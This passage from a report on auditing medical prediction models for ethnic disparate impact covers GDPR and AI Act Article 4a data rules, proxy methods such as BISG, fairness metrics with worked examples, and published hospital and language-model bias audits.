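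The main difficulty is the quality of the records. Ouyang, Limburg and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the impact of discordant and missing demographic information*, linked the primary care records of 5.86 million patients to Census Bureau data on the same people. The medical records lacked race and ethnicity for 19.3% of patients and disagreed with the census data for another 8.0%. Disagreements were most common for Native Americans, Pacific Islanders and people of more than one race, and rarest for white, Black and Asian patients. The gaps and disagreements affected the estimated differences between groups for all 50 health outcomes in the study. For example, the rate of type 2 diabetes among Native Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders changed by 24%.

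Other comparisons give similar or worse results. *Comparing EHR-recorded Race/Ethnicity to Self-reported Race/Ethnicity* found that medical records disagreed with participants' own answers about race for 12% of 217,546 people in All of Us, a large US research programme. *Error Rates in Race and Ethnicity Designation Across Large Pediatric Health Systems* compared children's recorded race with the answers of 4,333 parents at Michigan's three largest children's health systems. The record exactly matched the parent's answer for 41% to 78% of children, depending on the health system, according to ConsultantLive's *Error rates in race and ethnicity designation detected in pediatric records*.

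Ouyang and colleagues describe several reasons why records of a patient's race disagree. Receptionists and clinicians sometimes fill in race without asking the patient. Intake forms offer different choices, and some don't let patients pick more than one. People also change their answers, as about 6% did between the 2000 and 2010 censuses, so a disagreement is not always a mistake.

### How recording errors hide a disparity

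The model from the earlier example flags 80 of every 100 patients who need care in one ethnic group and 60 of every 100 in another. Suppose 1,000 patients in each group need care, and the hospital records 20% of each group as belonging to the other.

The patients recorded in the first group are then 800 real members, of whom the model flags 640, and 200 members of the second group, of whom it flags 120. The measured sensitivity is 760 out of 1,000, or 76%. For the second group it is 480 + 160 = 640 out of 1,000, or 64%. A real gap of 20 percentage points looks like a gap of 12. In general:

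measured gap = true gap × (1 − *a* − *b*)

Here *a* is the share of patients recorded in the first group who really belong to the second, and *b* is the share of those recorded in the second who really belong to the first. The formula assumes that the model treats misrecorded patients like other members of their real group.

The errors do more damage when one group is much smaller, as the third row of the table shows.

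| Patients who need care | Recording errors | Measured sensitivity, first group | Measured sensitivity, second group | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 and 1,000 | None | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
| 1,000 and 1,000 | 20% of each group | 76% | 64% | 12 points |
| 8,000 and 2,000 | 20% of each group | 78.8% | 70% | 8.8 points |
| 8,000 and 2,000 | 20% of the second group only | 79.0% | 60% | 19.0 points |

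In a hospital with 8,000 majority and 2,000 minority patients, errors in both groups' records can mean that half of the people recorded as minority patients belong to the majority. If the hospital only mistakes minority patients for majority patients, the measured gap between the groups hardly shrinks. An auditor therefore needs to know which group's patients are misrecorded, because the overall accuracy of the records is a poor guide to how much of a disparity they hide.

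### Whether the GDPR already allowed testing

Under the GDPR, ethnic origin and most information about disability are special category data, but age and sex are not. A European hospital can therefore compare a model's results for women and men more easily than its results for different ethnic groups.

National practice adds to the difficulty. Ireland's census asks about ethnic origin, but Germany's does not. In France, the Constitutional Council ruled in 2007 that studies of diversity and discrimination may use objective data but may not be based on ethnic origin or race. French surveys therefore tend to ask where people and their parents were born. Birthplace is an imperfect substitute in court because the Court of Justice held in Jyske Finans that country of birth is not the same as ethnic origin.

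In *Using sensitive data to prevent AI discrimination*, a summary of their 2023 paper, Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius conclude that the GDPR prohibited organisations in many circumstances from using ethnicity data to test AI for discrimination. They considered this a real obstacle, though some equality lawyers thought organisations were using data protection as an excuse for not collecting the data. Their main example is an employer that wants to know whether its recruitment software rejects applicants of certain ethnicities. Consent would usually be invalid, because applicants may feel unable to refuse. The GDPR's exception for legal claims requires an actual or imminent dispute. The exceptions for research and substantial public interest did not help either, because the researchers knew of no law in force in the EU that permitted such testing.

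Their argument is convincing for employers but slightly less so for hospitals. Article 9 has an exception for managing health services, and a hospital that already records ethnicity for medical reasons could argue that checking its own risk score is part of managing its service. It would have more trouble using the exception to start asking every patient about ethnic origin. Consent is also more realistic for a hospital than for an employer if the hospital asks patients after treatment ends, when they have little to lose by refusing.

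### From Article 10(5) to Article 4a

The original AI Act supplied the missing law for some organisations. Article 10(5) allowed the provider of a high-risk system to process special category data if this was strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Van Bekkum (2024) identified three weaknesses in it:

- It covered providers but not deployers, who know how the system works in practice.
- It covered bias in the data used to develop a system, but not bias that comes from the design of the algorithm or from the way people use it.
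- The Act did not specify which biases a provider had to correct.

The care-management score illustrates the second weakness. Its bias came from using cost as the label, so a provider could have checked the training data for missing groups or wrong entries without finding it.

Article 10(5) was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but six days earlier the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced it with a broader provision, Article 4a. Fazlioglu, in *Rewriting the rules of AI*, lists the wider legal basis for sensitive data among the main changes for providers and deployers. According to the regulation's preamble, Article 4a applies before the postponed duties for high-risk systems so that providers can lawfully look for bias while preparing for those duties.

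### The conditions, one by one

Every use of Article 4a must be "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias. Van Bekkum interprets the same phrase in Article 10(5) through the Court of Justice's privacy rulings, under which a measure must be precisely defined and the least intrusive one that would work. A hospital would have to decide in advance which bias it was looking for and how, and it could not use all its patients' data if a sample would do. Six further conditions apply:

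- **(a) No adequate substitute.** Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, must be unable to do the job effectively. Synthetic data are artificial records that imitate real ones.
- **(b) Limits on reuse.** Technical measures must restrict any other use of the data, and the organisation must apply state-of-the-art security and privacy protection, including pseudonymisation.
- **(c) Controlled access.** Only authorised people bound by confidentiality may see the data, and the organisation must document who does.
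- **(d) No sharing.** The organisation may not transmit or transfer the data to other parties or give them access.
- **(e) Deletion.** It must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
- **(f) Written reasons.** Its GDPR records must explain why it needed special category data and why other data would not have worked.

A hospital should usually be able to meet condition (a). As van Bekkum points out, producing realistic synthetic data requires a sample of real sensitive data. Synthetic data also can't show how a model has treated the hospital's own patients. An anonymised file of scores, outcomes and ethnic groups would work, but creating one normally means linking identifiable records first.

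Condition (d), the ban on sharing the data, causes more trouble. Suppose the Lyon hospital asks patients about their ethnic origin and finds that the care-management score misses too many patients from one group. The company in Massachusetts is best placed to correct the model, but the hospital is not allowed to send it the ethnic data. The hospital could send totals that identify nobody, and the company could then try another label and return the new scores for the hospital to test. It is unclear whether the ban also covers a processor that only follows the hospital's instructions. An Ohio hospital could give its vendor the records under a HIPAA contract.

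Deletion protects patients but makes repeated testing expensive, because the hospital may have to collect the data again when the vendor updates the model a year later. A patient who sues after the deletion may find only the hospital's summary of its test. The duty to delete should cover the copy used for testing, but not ethnic data that the hospital lawfully keeps in medical records for treatment, because those data have a different purpose and legal basis.

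Everyone who relies on Article 4a must meet all six conditions, but their purposes for testing differ, and testing is compulsory only for some of them.

| | Providers of high-risk systems | Deployers of high-risk systems, and providers and deployers of other AI |
|---|---|---|
| Bias they may look for | Bias in the data used to develop the system, as Article 10(2) requires | Any bias likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or to cause unlawful discrimination |
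| Duty to look for it | Yes, once the postponed rules apply | None under Article 4a |
| Likely ground under GDPR Article 6 | Legal obligation, once the duty applies | Public task or legitimate interests |

Article 4a largely fixes the first two weaknesses that van Bekkum found, since a hospital that bought a system can now test it on its own patients while using it. The hospital can also test systems that are not high-risk, such as a model that predicts missed appointments, if bias in them is likely to harm patients' health. But the article covers only AI systems and models, so a fixed formula such as the kidney equation probably falls outside it. To test the formula for ethnic bias, a hospital would then still need one of the GDPR's older exceptions.

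### Whether a hospital may collect new data

Article 4a permits organisations to "process" special category data. It does not expressly mention collecting data, but the GDPR's definition of processing includes collection. The wording therefore allows a hospital that has never recorded ethnicity to start asking about it in order to test a model.

Article 4a is better read as allowing hospitals to collect new data. If it covered only data that an organisation already has, it would be useless in the countries that most need it, because their hospitals have nothing to reuse. The narrower reading has some support, since the article calls such processing exceptional and its conditions on reuse and deletion would make equal sense for existing data. Even on the broader reading, strict necessity would usually limit a hospital to a sample of patients, who could still decline to answer. A French hospital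 would also have to consider the 2007 constitutional ruling, and it is uncertain how a French court would reconcile that ruling with an EU regulation that permits but does not require the processing.

In *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026*, issued in January 2026, the two EU data protection authorities supported the extension to deployers and other AI systems in principle. But they worried about abuse, and criticised the European Commission's draft for weakening "strictly necessary" to "necessary" for providers of high-risk systems and to "necessary and proportionate" for everyone else. They wanted the law to allow sensitive data to be used for lower-risk systems only where the harm from bias would be sufficiently serious, to give examples, and to state clearly whether testing was compulsory.

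The final text meets most of these objections. It restores the strict necessity requirement for everyone, restricts the kinds of bias that justify the processing, and states that deployers and providers of other systems have no obligation to test for bias. The only example, in the preamble, concerns tools for assessing applications for public permits and licences, which is little help to a hospital. The legislators did not add a separate test of seriousness, so a company could still collect ethnic data for a trivial product by exaggerating the harm that bias might do. Data protection authorities could, however, demand to see its written reasons.

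### Surveys and surnames

Many organisations that lack records of race or ethnicity use a substitute. The most reliable is a survey that asks a sample of patients for this information. The sample has to be fairly large, because sensitivity is measured only among patients who needed care. With 100 such patients from each group, a measured gap in sensitivity of 20 percentage points would have a margin of error of about 12 points. With 400 from each, the margin would be about 6 points. The result will be misleading if the patients who answer differ from those who don't, for instance because people who distrust the hospital ignore its letters.

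Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG) requires no questions. Researchers on health disparities developed it to estimate a person's race from surname and address, and US regulators later used it to investigate lenders. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, give the formula:

P(*r* | *s*, *g*) = P(*r* | *s*) × P(*g* | *r*) ÷ the sum of the same product over all races

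P(*r* | *s*) is the share of people with surname *s* who belong to race *r*, and P(*g* | *r*) is the share of all people of that race who live in area *g*. Suppose there are only two groups, and 40% of people with a patient's surname are Black and 60% are white. Her neighbourhood is home to 3 of every 100,000 Black people in the country and 1 of every 100,000 white people. The probability that she is Black is (0.4 × 3) ÷ (0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 1) = 1.2 ÷ 1.8, or about 67%.

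The calculation assumes that, among people of the same race, surname is unrelated to where they live. That is often false, because relatives with the same surname live near each other. The census lists of surnames also leave out many rarer minority names, according to *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024). BISG gave the wrong race for 15.1% of people in Florida voter data, according to *STRATA* (2025), a paper on race estimates in lending and housing. BISG often classified members of minorities who lived in affluent areas as white.

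Such errors can make a medical test for bias understate or overstate a disparity. Xin and colleagues show mathematically that misclassification mixes the groups and pulls the measured disparity towards zero, as in the worked example. But the errors may also be related to the outcome. If BISG identifies mainly the Black patients who live in poor, mostly Black neighbourhoods, and those patients have the worst access to care, a hospital could overestimate the overall gap between Black and white patients. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023) shows that the standard estimate is biased unless race has no further connection with the outcome once surname, address and the other recorded facts are known, and a hospital looking for racial bias can hardly assume this.

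BISG is still useful in the United States as a first check when many patients' race is missing, especially if the hospital can compare the estimates with a sample of patients' own answers. It is much less useful in the EU. It needs population figures by race, surname and area, which France does not produce, and using it doesn't exempt a hospital from the law on special category data.

### Trusted third parties and encrypted computation

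The ethnic data can also stay with an organisation that already has them. The hospital sends that organisation coded scores and outcomes, and the organisation links them to ethnic origin and returns only totals for each group. Van Bekkum suggests national statistics offices for a similar role. In 2024, Statistics Netherlands supplied such totals for a review of how the Dutch student finance agency selected students for fraud checks. The totals showed that the agency had checked students with family origins outside Europe disproportionately often.

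Ouyang and colleagues worked in much the same way. The Census Bureau was able to replace identifying details with a code for 97.7% of eligible patients, and the researchers never saw names or addresses. This arrangement depends on a trustworthy body that has the data and the legal authority to link them. A European hospital would also need a legal basis for sending health data to such a body, and Article 4a is unlikely to provide one because condition (d) bans sharing.

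With encrypted computation, no single organisation needs to see the ethnic data. In a simple version, a patient's phone records her answer as 1 if she belongs to a given ethnic group and 0 if not, then splits it into two random-looking numbers that add up to the answer. For a 1, it might send 7 to the hospital and −6 to a university. Each institution adds up the numbers it received for the patients whom the model flagged. If the hospital's total is 412 and the university's is −352, the totals sum to 60, so the model flagged 60 members of the group. Neither institution can tell how a patient answered unless they combine the two numbers her phone sent.

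This method still requires patients to answer, and a total based on two or three people could reveal who they are. It is also unclear whether the method takes the hospital outside the GDPR, since the hospital has still arranged for the collection of ethnic data. The method is legally useful mainly as evidence that the hospital used state-of-the-art privacy protection. *Fairness versus Privacy*, an article from a research group at VU Amsterdam, describes privacy-preserving methods for bias testing as understudied and calls for researchers to work on them with companies and public bodies.

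### The dispute over ethnic data

The argument for collecting data on ethnicity is that bias can go undetected without them. Obermeyer and colleagues could not have measured the bias in the care-management score without the hospital's records of race. Where nobody collects such data, a biased model can stay in use for years without anyone breaking a privacy rule.

The argument against collecting race and ethnicity data is that they can be used to harm the people they describe. In the occupied Netherlands, the Nazis used the population register, which included religion, to find Jews. The Dutch tax administration's use of nationality in its benefit checks is a more recent example. In July 2025, the Associated Press reported that the US agency in charge of Medicaid had agreed to give immigration officers access to enrollees' addresses and ethnicities. A judge later limited the sharing in states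 that sued, but patients who read such reports may still reasonably leave the ethnicity question blank or stay away from the clinic.

Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius add that a company might use bias testing as a pretext for collecting sensitive data, and that having the data doesn't guarantee that it can correct the bias. They found the question so difficult that their opinion kept changing while they wrote their paper, and they left the decision to politicians.

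The two sides are partly arguing about different practices. In the historical abuses, officials could search lasting records that linked named people to an ethnic group or nationality. A hospital can test a risk score with a temporary sample, or with totals from a body that already has the data, and Article 4a permits little more than that. The risk from such testing is small enough to justify it for a model used to decide who gets scarce care. Testing is harder to justify for a minor administrative tool, or in a country where patients have good reason to expect the government to demand the data.

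### Changes to federal data collection in the United States

No federal rule forbids American hospitals from recording patients' race or comparing a model's results by race. But the Trump administration has removed some incentives to use such data. In August 2025, CMS dropped a quality measure under which hospitals reported whether they collected demographic data and compared their results between groups. The Bondi guidance may also make hospital lawyers wary of putting a racial analysis in writing.

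The categories are also changing. In 2024, the federal government merged its separate questions on race and Hispanic ethnicity into one, added a category for people of Middle Eastern or North African origin, and told agencies to collect more detail. Agencies had until 2029 to switch, but in December 2025 a White House official said the administration was reviewing the new categories. Ouyang and colleagues warn that records become inconsistent when agencies adopt new standards at different times, and that hospitals and other private bodies vary even more. A patient with Egyptian parents may be listed as white in a hospital's old records and Middle Eastern in its new ones, so an auditor comparing the two could mistake the effect of the new categories for a change in the model.

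## How to audit a medical model for disparate impact

An audit for disparate impact compares what a model does for different groups of patients and checks whether the hospital has a good reason for any difference. No American or European law sets out a complete method. A thorough audit has eight steps, and the table shows which laws require, reward or restrict each one in December 2026. A law rewards a step if the step is optional but would help the hospital answer a regulator or a patient. "Later" marks AI Act duties that have not started.

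| Step | Required by | Rewarded by | Restricted by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Name the decision and who is affected | GDPR impact assessment; section 92.210, for tools that measure a protected characteristic | EU equality law | None |
| 2. Question the label | AI Act (provider, later) | Section 92.210; GDPR accuracy principle | None |
| 3. Choose the groups | AI Act (provider, later) | Section 92.210; EU equality law | GDPR Article 9 and AI Act Article 4a, for ethnicity and disability |
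| 4. Measure the results | AI Act (provider, later) | Section 92.210; EU equality law | GDPR Article 9 and AI Act Article 4a |
| 5. Explain the gap | AI Act (provider, later), for gaps that come from the data | EU equality law; Title VI, as evidence about intent | None |
| 6. Search for alternatives | EU equality law, in effect, once a claimant shows a disadvantage; section 92.210, as one way to reduce risk | GDPR fairness principle | Title VI, if race drives the choice |
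| 7. Record the choice | GDPR; AI Act (provider, later) | Section 92.210; EU equality law | AI Act Article 4a, which makes the hospital delete its test data |
| 8. Monitor | Section 92.210, for new and changed tools; GDPR, when the risk changes; AI Act (provider and deployer, later) | EU equality law | AI Act Article 4a |

The hardest part of the audit for a European hospital will be obtaining ethnic data for steps 3 and 4. An American hospital usually has the data but takes a legal risk if it acts on them carelessly in step 6.

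### The decision, the label and the groups

The auditor first writes down the decision that follows from the score, because a score affects patients only when someone acts on it. If a flag gets patients into a nursing programme, the patients who lose out are those the model misses. When the score warns of opioid misuse, a patient flagged by mistake can be denied pain relief. The people affected include everyone who could have received the service, even patients whose files nobody at the hospital opened. If staff can overrule the model, the auditor should compare the groups on both the model's output and the staff's decisions.

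The auditor then asks whether two equally ill patients could have different labels because one of them received less care. This can happen when the label is cost, as the care-management study showed. It can also happen when the label is a count of recorded diagnoses, since a patient who never sees a doctor has no recorded diagnoses. It helps to check the label against a measure that depends less on access to care, such as blood tests from a random sample of patients.

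To choose which groups to compare, an American hospital can start from the protected grounds in Section 1557, while French law lists more than twenty. The audit should also cover combinations of groups, because a model can work for women in general and for Black patients in general but badly for Black women. The auditor should choose the groups before seeing any results, because about one in twenty comparisons will look significant at the usual 5% level even if no real differences exist.

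### Two models for 500 places

Suppose a hospital has 10,000 patients and can offer a nurse to 500 of them. Group A has 8,000 patients, of whom 800 are in high need, and group B has 2,000, of whom 300 are in high need. The hospital is choosing between a model trained on cost and a model trained on need. The cost model flags 440 patients in group A, of whom 330 are in high need, and 60 in group B, of whom 54 are in high need. The need model flags 380 patients in group A, of whom 304 are in high need, and 120 in group B, of whom 96 are in high need.

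The selection rate is the share of a group that the model flags. Sensitivity is the share of patients in need that the model flags. Precision is the share of flagged patients who are in need.

| | Cost model, group A | Cost model, group B | Need model, group A | Need model, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 5.5% | 3.0% | 4.75% | 6.0% |
| Sensitivity | 41.3% | 18.0% | 38.0% | 32.0% |
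| Precision | 75% | 90% | 80% | 80% |

With the same 500 places, the need model identifies 400 high-need patients and the cost model identifies 384. The need model identifies 42 more high-need patients in group B but 26 fewer in group A, and the gap in sensitivity between the groups falls from 23 percentage points to 6.

The cost model's 90% precision in group B is a warning sign, because it suggests that patients in group B had to be more obviously ill than those in group A before the model flagged them.

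Overall accuracy, which vendors like to quote, would hide all this. The cost model classifies about 91.7% of the 10,000 patients correctly, and the need model about 92.0%. A model that flagged nobody would classify about 89% correctly.

### Why the four-fifths rule misleads in medicine

Many software packages for testing fairness report the ratio between two groups' selection rates and flag it if it is below 0.8. This threshold comes from the four-fifths rule in hiring guidelines that four US federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under the rule, agencies generally treat a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The guidelines allow exceptions, for instance when the numbers are small.

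The cost model selects group B at 3.0 ÷ 5.5 = 0.55 of group A's rate, so it rightly fails the rule. The need model selects group A at 4.75 ÷ 6.0 = 0.79 of group B's rate, so it also fails, apparently for discriminating against group A. But sensitivity is still higher in group A, where a high-need patient has a 38% chance of getting a nurse, compared with 32% in group B.

The hospital could pass the test by moving one place from a patient in group B to a patient in group A. The counts would then be 381 and 119, and the ratio would be 0.8004. The change would make no medical sense if the patient in group B needed the nurse more.

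The rule goes wrong because it compares everyone in each group, and the groups differ in how many people need the service. For any group:

selection rate = share in need × sensitivity ÷ precision

If the programme had enough places for everyone in need, a perfect model would flag 10% of group A and 15% of group B. Its ratio would be 0.67, which is worse than the need model's. The rule assumes that different groups contain similar shares of qualified applicants, which is reasonable in hiring. But rates of illness often differ between groups, and a programme for ill people should reflect that.

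A harmful model can also pass the four-fifths rule. If a model flagged 5% of each group but found 40% of the patients in need in group A and 25% in group B, the ratio of its flagging rates would be 1.0. The real care-management score flagged a much larger share of Black patients than of white patients, so the rule would have indicated a possible disparate impact on white patients.

The selection ratio is still worth calculating because it is easy to obtain and requires no data on who was ill. A low ratio is a reason to look further, but the auditor can conclude little from it until she knows how much need there is in each group.

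### Why calibration and equal error rates conflict

An auditor might want a model to be equally good for both groups in every respect. When need differs between the groups, that is mathematically impossible for any realistic model. Chouldechova (2017) set out the relationship for yes-or-no predictions in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*. If *p* is the share of a group in need, then:

false positive rate = *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) × (1 − precision) ÷ precision × sensitivity

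The false positive rate is the share of patients not in need whom the model flags. In a group of *N* patients, of whom a share *p* are in need, the model correctly flags *N* × *p* × sensitivity. For each correct flag, it makes (1 − precision) ÷ precision incorrect ones. The false positive rate is the total number of incorrect flags divided by the *N* × (1 − *p*) patients not in need.

Calibration requires a flag to have the same precision in both groups, so that flagged patients have the same chance of real need in either one. Suppose a third model had a precision of 80% and a sensitivity of 36.4% in both groups. The formula gives a false positive rate of 1.0% in group A and 1.6% in group B, because *p* is 0.10 in group A and 0.15 in group B. Making the false positive rates equal as well, while keeping sensitivity equal and filling the same 500 places, would require a precision of about 78%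 in group A and 85% in group B, so a flag would no longer mean the same chance of real need in both groups.

The conflict disappears only if need is equally common in both groups or the model makes no mistakes. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a similar result for risk scores that can take many values.

These proofs do not matter much for a nursing programme. The hospital can aim for equal sensitivity and equal precision and accept different false positive rates, because an unnecessary call from a nurse does a healthy patient no great harm. The choice is much harder for the opioid score, where a false positive means untreated pain and a false negative may mean an overdose.

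The formula is also accurate only if the hospital knows which patients are in high need. Suppose another 60 patients in group B were in high need but had never been diagnosed, and the need model flagged none of them. Its real sensitivity in group B would be 96 out of 360, or 27%, and the hospital could not detect the difference from its own data.

### Which measure fits which legal test

The legal tests differ, so an auditor needs more than one measure. For disparate treatment or direct discrimination, the most useful check is to change only the patient's race or sex in the input and see whether the output changes. The old kidney equation would fail this check, but the care-management score would pass it.

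Indirect discrimination requires a disadvantage compared with other people. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2021), in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, studied how the EU Court of Justice has made such comparisons and found no fixed threshold that a programmer could build into a test. In Seymour-Smith (1999), for example, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met a British rule on who could claim unfair dismissal. The Court said this difference did not appear considerable, but that a smaller one could be evidence of discrimination if it persisted for years.

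The three researchers propose a measure called conditional demographic disparity as a common starting point for courts. It compares a group's share of the people who received a benefit with its share of those who did not, among people who are alike in some legitimate respect. In the example, the natural choice is to compare patients with high need. Under the cost model, group B makes up 14% of the high-need patients who get a nurse and 34% of those who don't. Under the need model, the figures are 24% and 29%. A judge can understand these numbers without statistical training, and they lead to the same conclusion as the sensitivities.

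*Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, their second paper from the same year, criticises measures based on error rates. These measures treat the label as the truth, so a model can score well on them while repeating whatever injustice shaped the label. The paper argues that EU law aims to change unequal conditions, not only to avoid worsening them, so an organisation that relies on these measures may have to justify the result. It recommends measures that start from who receives the benefit.

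Their criticism is right about the cost model. If the hospital had tested how well the model identified *expensive* patients, the error rates might have been equal. The criticism is less persuasive once the hospital has a sound measure of need, because equal selection rates would then give nurses to less ill patients in one group while sicker patients in the other went without. Their idea of comparing people who share a relevant characteristic solves much of this problem, provided the hospital chooses that characteristic carefully. If it had compared patients with equal past costs, it would have missed most of the disparity.

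At the justification stage, the auditor compares the two models. The hospital aims to get nurses to high-need patients, and the need model does this at least as well as the cost model, reaching 400 of them instead of 384. In Lyon, those figures would undermine any claim that the cost model was necessary. In Ohio, they would help a hospital that switched models show that it made reasonable efforts under section 92.210.

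### Chance and small groups

Even a large hospital may have few patients in need in some groups. In the example, the margin of error for the gap in sensitivity, at the usual 95% level, comes from:

1.96 × √( *s*₁(1 − *s*₁) ÷ *n*₁ + *s*₂(1 − *s*₂) ÷ *n*₂ )

Here *s* is a group's sensitivity and *n* is its number of patients in need. The cost model's gap is 23.3 points, give or take 5.5, which is too large to attribute to chance. The need model's gap is 6 points, give or take 6.3, so chance alone could account for it. An auditor should report this second gap as uncertain and should not conclude that the model is equally sensitive for both groups.

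The need model's advantage in finding patients is also uncertain. Both models scored the same people, so only the patients in need whom one model found and the other missed can show which is better. There are at least 68 such patients, because the need model finds 26 fewer in group A and 42 more in group B. Even if there are only 68, the net gain of 16 is just within the range that chance could produce. The hospital can say that the need model finds about as many patients as the other model, which is all the legal argument requires.

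American courts have long treated a difference of more than "two or three standard deviations" as unlikely to be due to chance, a rough guide from two 1977 Supreme Court cases, one on jury selection and one on hiring teachers. The gap in sensitivity is about seven standard deviations for the cost model and about 1.8 for the need model.

For a group with only 30 patients in need, a measured sensitivity of 32% has a margin of error of about 17 percentage points either way. To reduce this margin, the hospital can combine several years of data or share results with other hospitals that use the same model. It can also ask the vendor for national figures, though the model may perform differently at this hospital. Merging small groups as "other" also reduces the margin but can hide the group that is worst off.

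### Explaining what remains

Once the auditor has found a gap, she has to find out where it comes from. Changing the label reduced the gap in the example from 23 points to 6, so cost was the main cause. To examine the rest, she could divide the patients in high need by whether they had seen a primary care doctor in the past year. Suppose she found these numbers:

| High-need patients | Group A flagged | Group B flagged |
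|---|---|---|
| Saw a doctor | 296 of 720 (41%) | 86 of 200 (43%) |
| Did not see a doctor | 8 of 80 (10%) | 10 of 100 (10%) |

Within each row, the model treats the groups almost alike. It misses more patients in group B because a third of that group had not seen a doctor, compared with a tenth of group A, and the model has little information about such people. A new formula would not help much, so the hospital would do better to contact patients who have no recent visits or to reserve some places for referrals from community clinics.

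This explanation shows which alternative the hospital should consider. It doesn't excuse the hospital under EU law, because a practice can disadvantage a group through another factor that is more common in that group. In the United States, it is evidence that the gap has a cause other than intent to exclude anyone, as long as the hospital then acts to address it.

### Searching for a less discriminatory model

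Research on model multiplicity has weakened developers' earlier assumption that making a model fairer would make it less accurate. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) explains that models with similar accuracy can differ in other respects, including fairness. Two models may make the same predictions in different ways, as a simple formula and a large collection of decision trees sometimes do. They may also be equally accurate overall but make different predictions for particular people. In that case, a hospital can sometimes choose the model that misses fewer patients in a disadvantaged group without losing overall accuracy.

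The last step of the American disparate-impact test is to determine whether a less discriminatory alternative to the model exists. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) notes that federal and state regulators had told firms to search for such alternatives during development. The federal regulators gave that advice before the April 2025 executive order against disparate-impact liability, so a hospital should not assume that any federal agency still asks for a search.

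A search could go on indefinitely, because the next model might always be better. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) offers a way to decide when a developer has done enough. It treats each newly trained model as a random draw from all the models the developer could have produced, and uses the results so far to estimate how much further searching would help. For example, if a developer trains 99 models in the same way, changing only the random starting point, the chance that the hundredth will beat the best of them is 1 in 100. The developer could show a court this kind of calculation instead of just asserting that it had tried hard.

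The guarantee covers only the kind of model that the developer was sampling. Retraining the cost model, however many times, would produce only more models that predict cost. The largest improvement in the care-management study came from a different label, which random retraining would not have found. A sensible search therefore begins with labels and inputs, then tries different thresholds and ways of combining the score with referrals, and leaves random variation until last. The hospital should also test the selected model on patients whose data was not used in the search, because the best of a hundred models scores highest partly by luck.

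An American hospital also needs a medical reason for its choice, because picking a model to reach a racial quota could be disparate treatment.

### Two audits from 2025

New York City's public hospital system tested two models in its patient records software, one predicting emergency visits for asthma and the other predicting unplanned readmissions (Mackin, Major and colleagues, 2025, *Identifying and mitigating algorithmic bias in the safety net*). For each model, the researchers compared the share of patients it missed across groups defined by race and ethnicity, sex, language and type of insurance. That share differed most by race and ethnicity for the asthma model and by insurance for the readmission model.

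The team then tried two ways of reducing the gaps without retraining either model, which matters to hospitals that cannot alter a vendor's product. The first method set a separate threshold for each group. The second reclassified patients with scores near the threshold, depending on their group. The team decided in advance that a method would count as successful if no group's miss rate differed by 5 percentage points or more, accuracy fell by less than 10%, and the number of alerts changed by less than 20%. Only separate thresholds met all three conditions.

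Setting separate thresholds for different groups takes few resources, and the team published a guide so that other hospitals could copy the method. But for the asthma model, it means that two patients with the same score can get different treatment because of their race, which is very hard to defend under US law. Separate thresholds by insurance type carry less risk, because insurance type is not a protected characteristic. A hospital copying the audit can safely adopt its measurements and set targets beforehand, but should look for another way to correct racial disparities.

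Language models need another kind of audit because a description of the patient anywhere in the text can affect their answers. In *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models*, Omar, Soffer and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on 1,000 emergency cases, half real and half invented. They wrote 32 versions of each case, changing only the patient's background and leaving it out of one version. The models gave more than 1.7 million answers on questions including urgency, tests and treatment.

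The models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments more often for patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. For some LGBTQIA+ groups, they recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often as doctors considered appropriate. They recommended advanced scans more often for patients described as wealthy.

Hospitals can now buy much newer models, so these numbers are weak evidence about any current product. A hospital could still use the same design to test its own triage tool with a few hundred cases. A tool could pass that test and still miss more sick people in one group, for instance because that group's notes are shorter, so the hospital would also have to measure sensitivity for each group on real patients.

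### Recording the choice and monitoring the model

The record should allow an outsider to reconstruct the decision. It should include the label and the reason for choosing it, the groups compared, the results with their margins of error, the alternatives, and who made the final choice. In the example, the hospital could write that the need model directs nurses to the patients the programme exists for, finds about as many of them as the cost model, and misses far fewer in the group that the cost model served worst. An American hospital should make sure that the medical reason is the true one and appears in documents written when the decision was made. In the EU, the record is also the hospital's best evidence that it considered less harmful means.

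A model that passes an audit one year can fail the next if the vendor updates it, a clinic closes or a new group of patients arrives. The hospital should repeat the audit after any such change and otherwise at fixed intervals. Frequent checks have limited value for small groups. If group B has 300 patients in need a year, a quarterly check covers only about 75 of them, and the margin of error for the model's sensitivity in that group is nearly 11 points. An annual check would halve that margin.

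The model can also distort the data later used to retrain it. Patients who get a nurse have more appointments, so doctors record more of their illnesses than those of other patients who may be just as ill. A model retrained on those records will score the first group as sicker. The hospital can limit this by offering a full assessment each year to a small random sample of patients whom the model did not flag, which would also show how many people in need it misses.

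### The AI Act's duty to look for bias

Article 10(2) of the AI Act comes closest to a legal requirement for an audit of this kind. It binds the provider of a high-risk system, not the hospital that uses it. The European Commission's *Article 10*, a consolidated text that includes the 2026 amendments, lists what the provider's management of its data must cover. Four items bear directly on bias:

- Under point (d), the provider must set out its assumptions, in particular about "the information that the data are supposed to measure and represent".
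- Under point (f), it must examine the data for biases likely to affect health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to unlawful discrimination.
- Under point (g), it must take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate those biases.
- Under point (h), it must identify gaps in the data that prevent compliance and work out how to deal with them.

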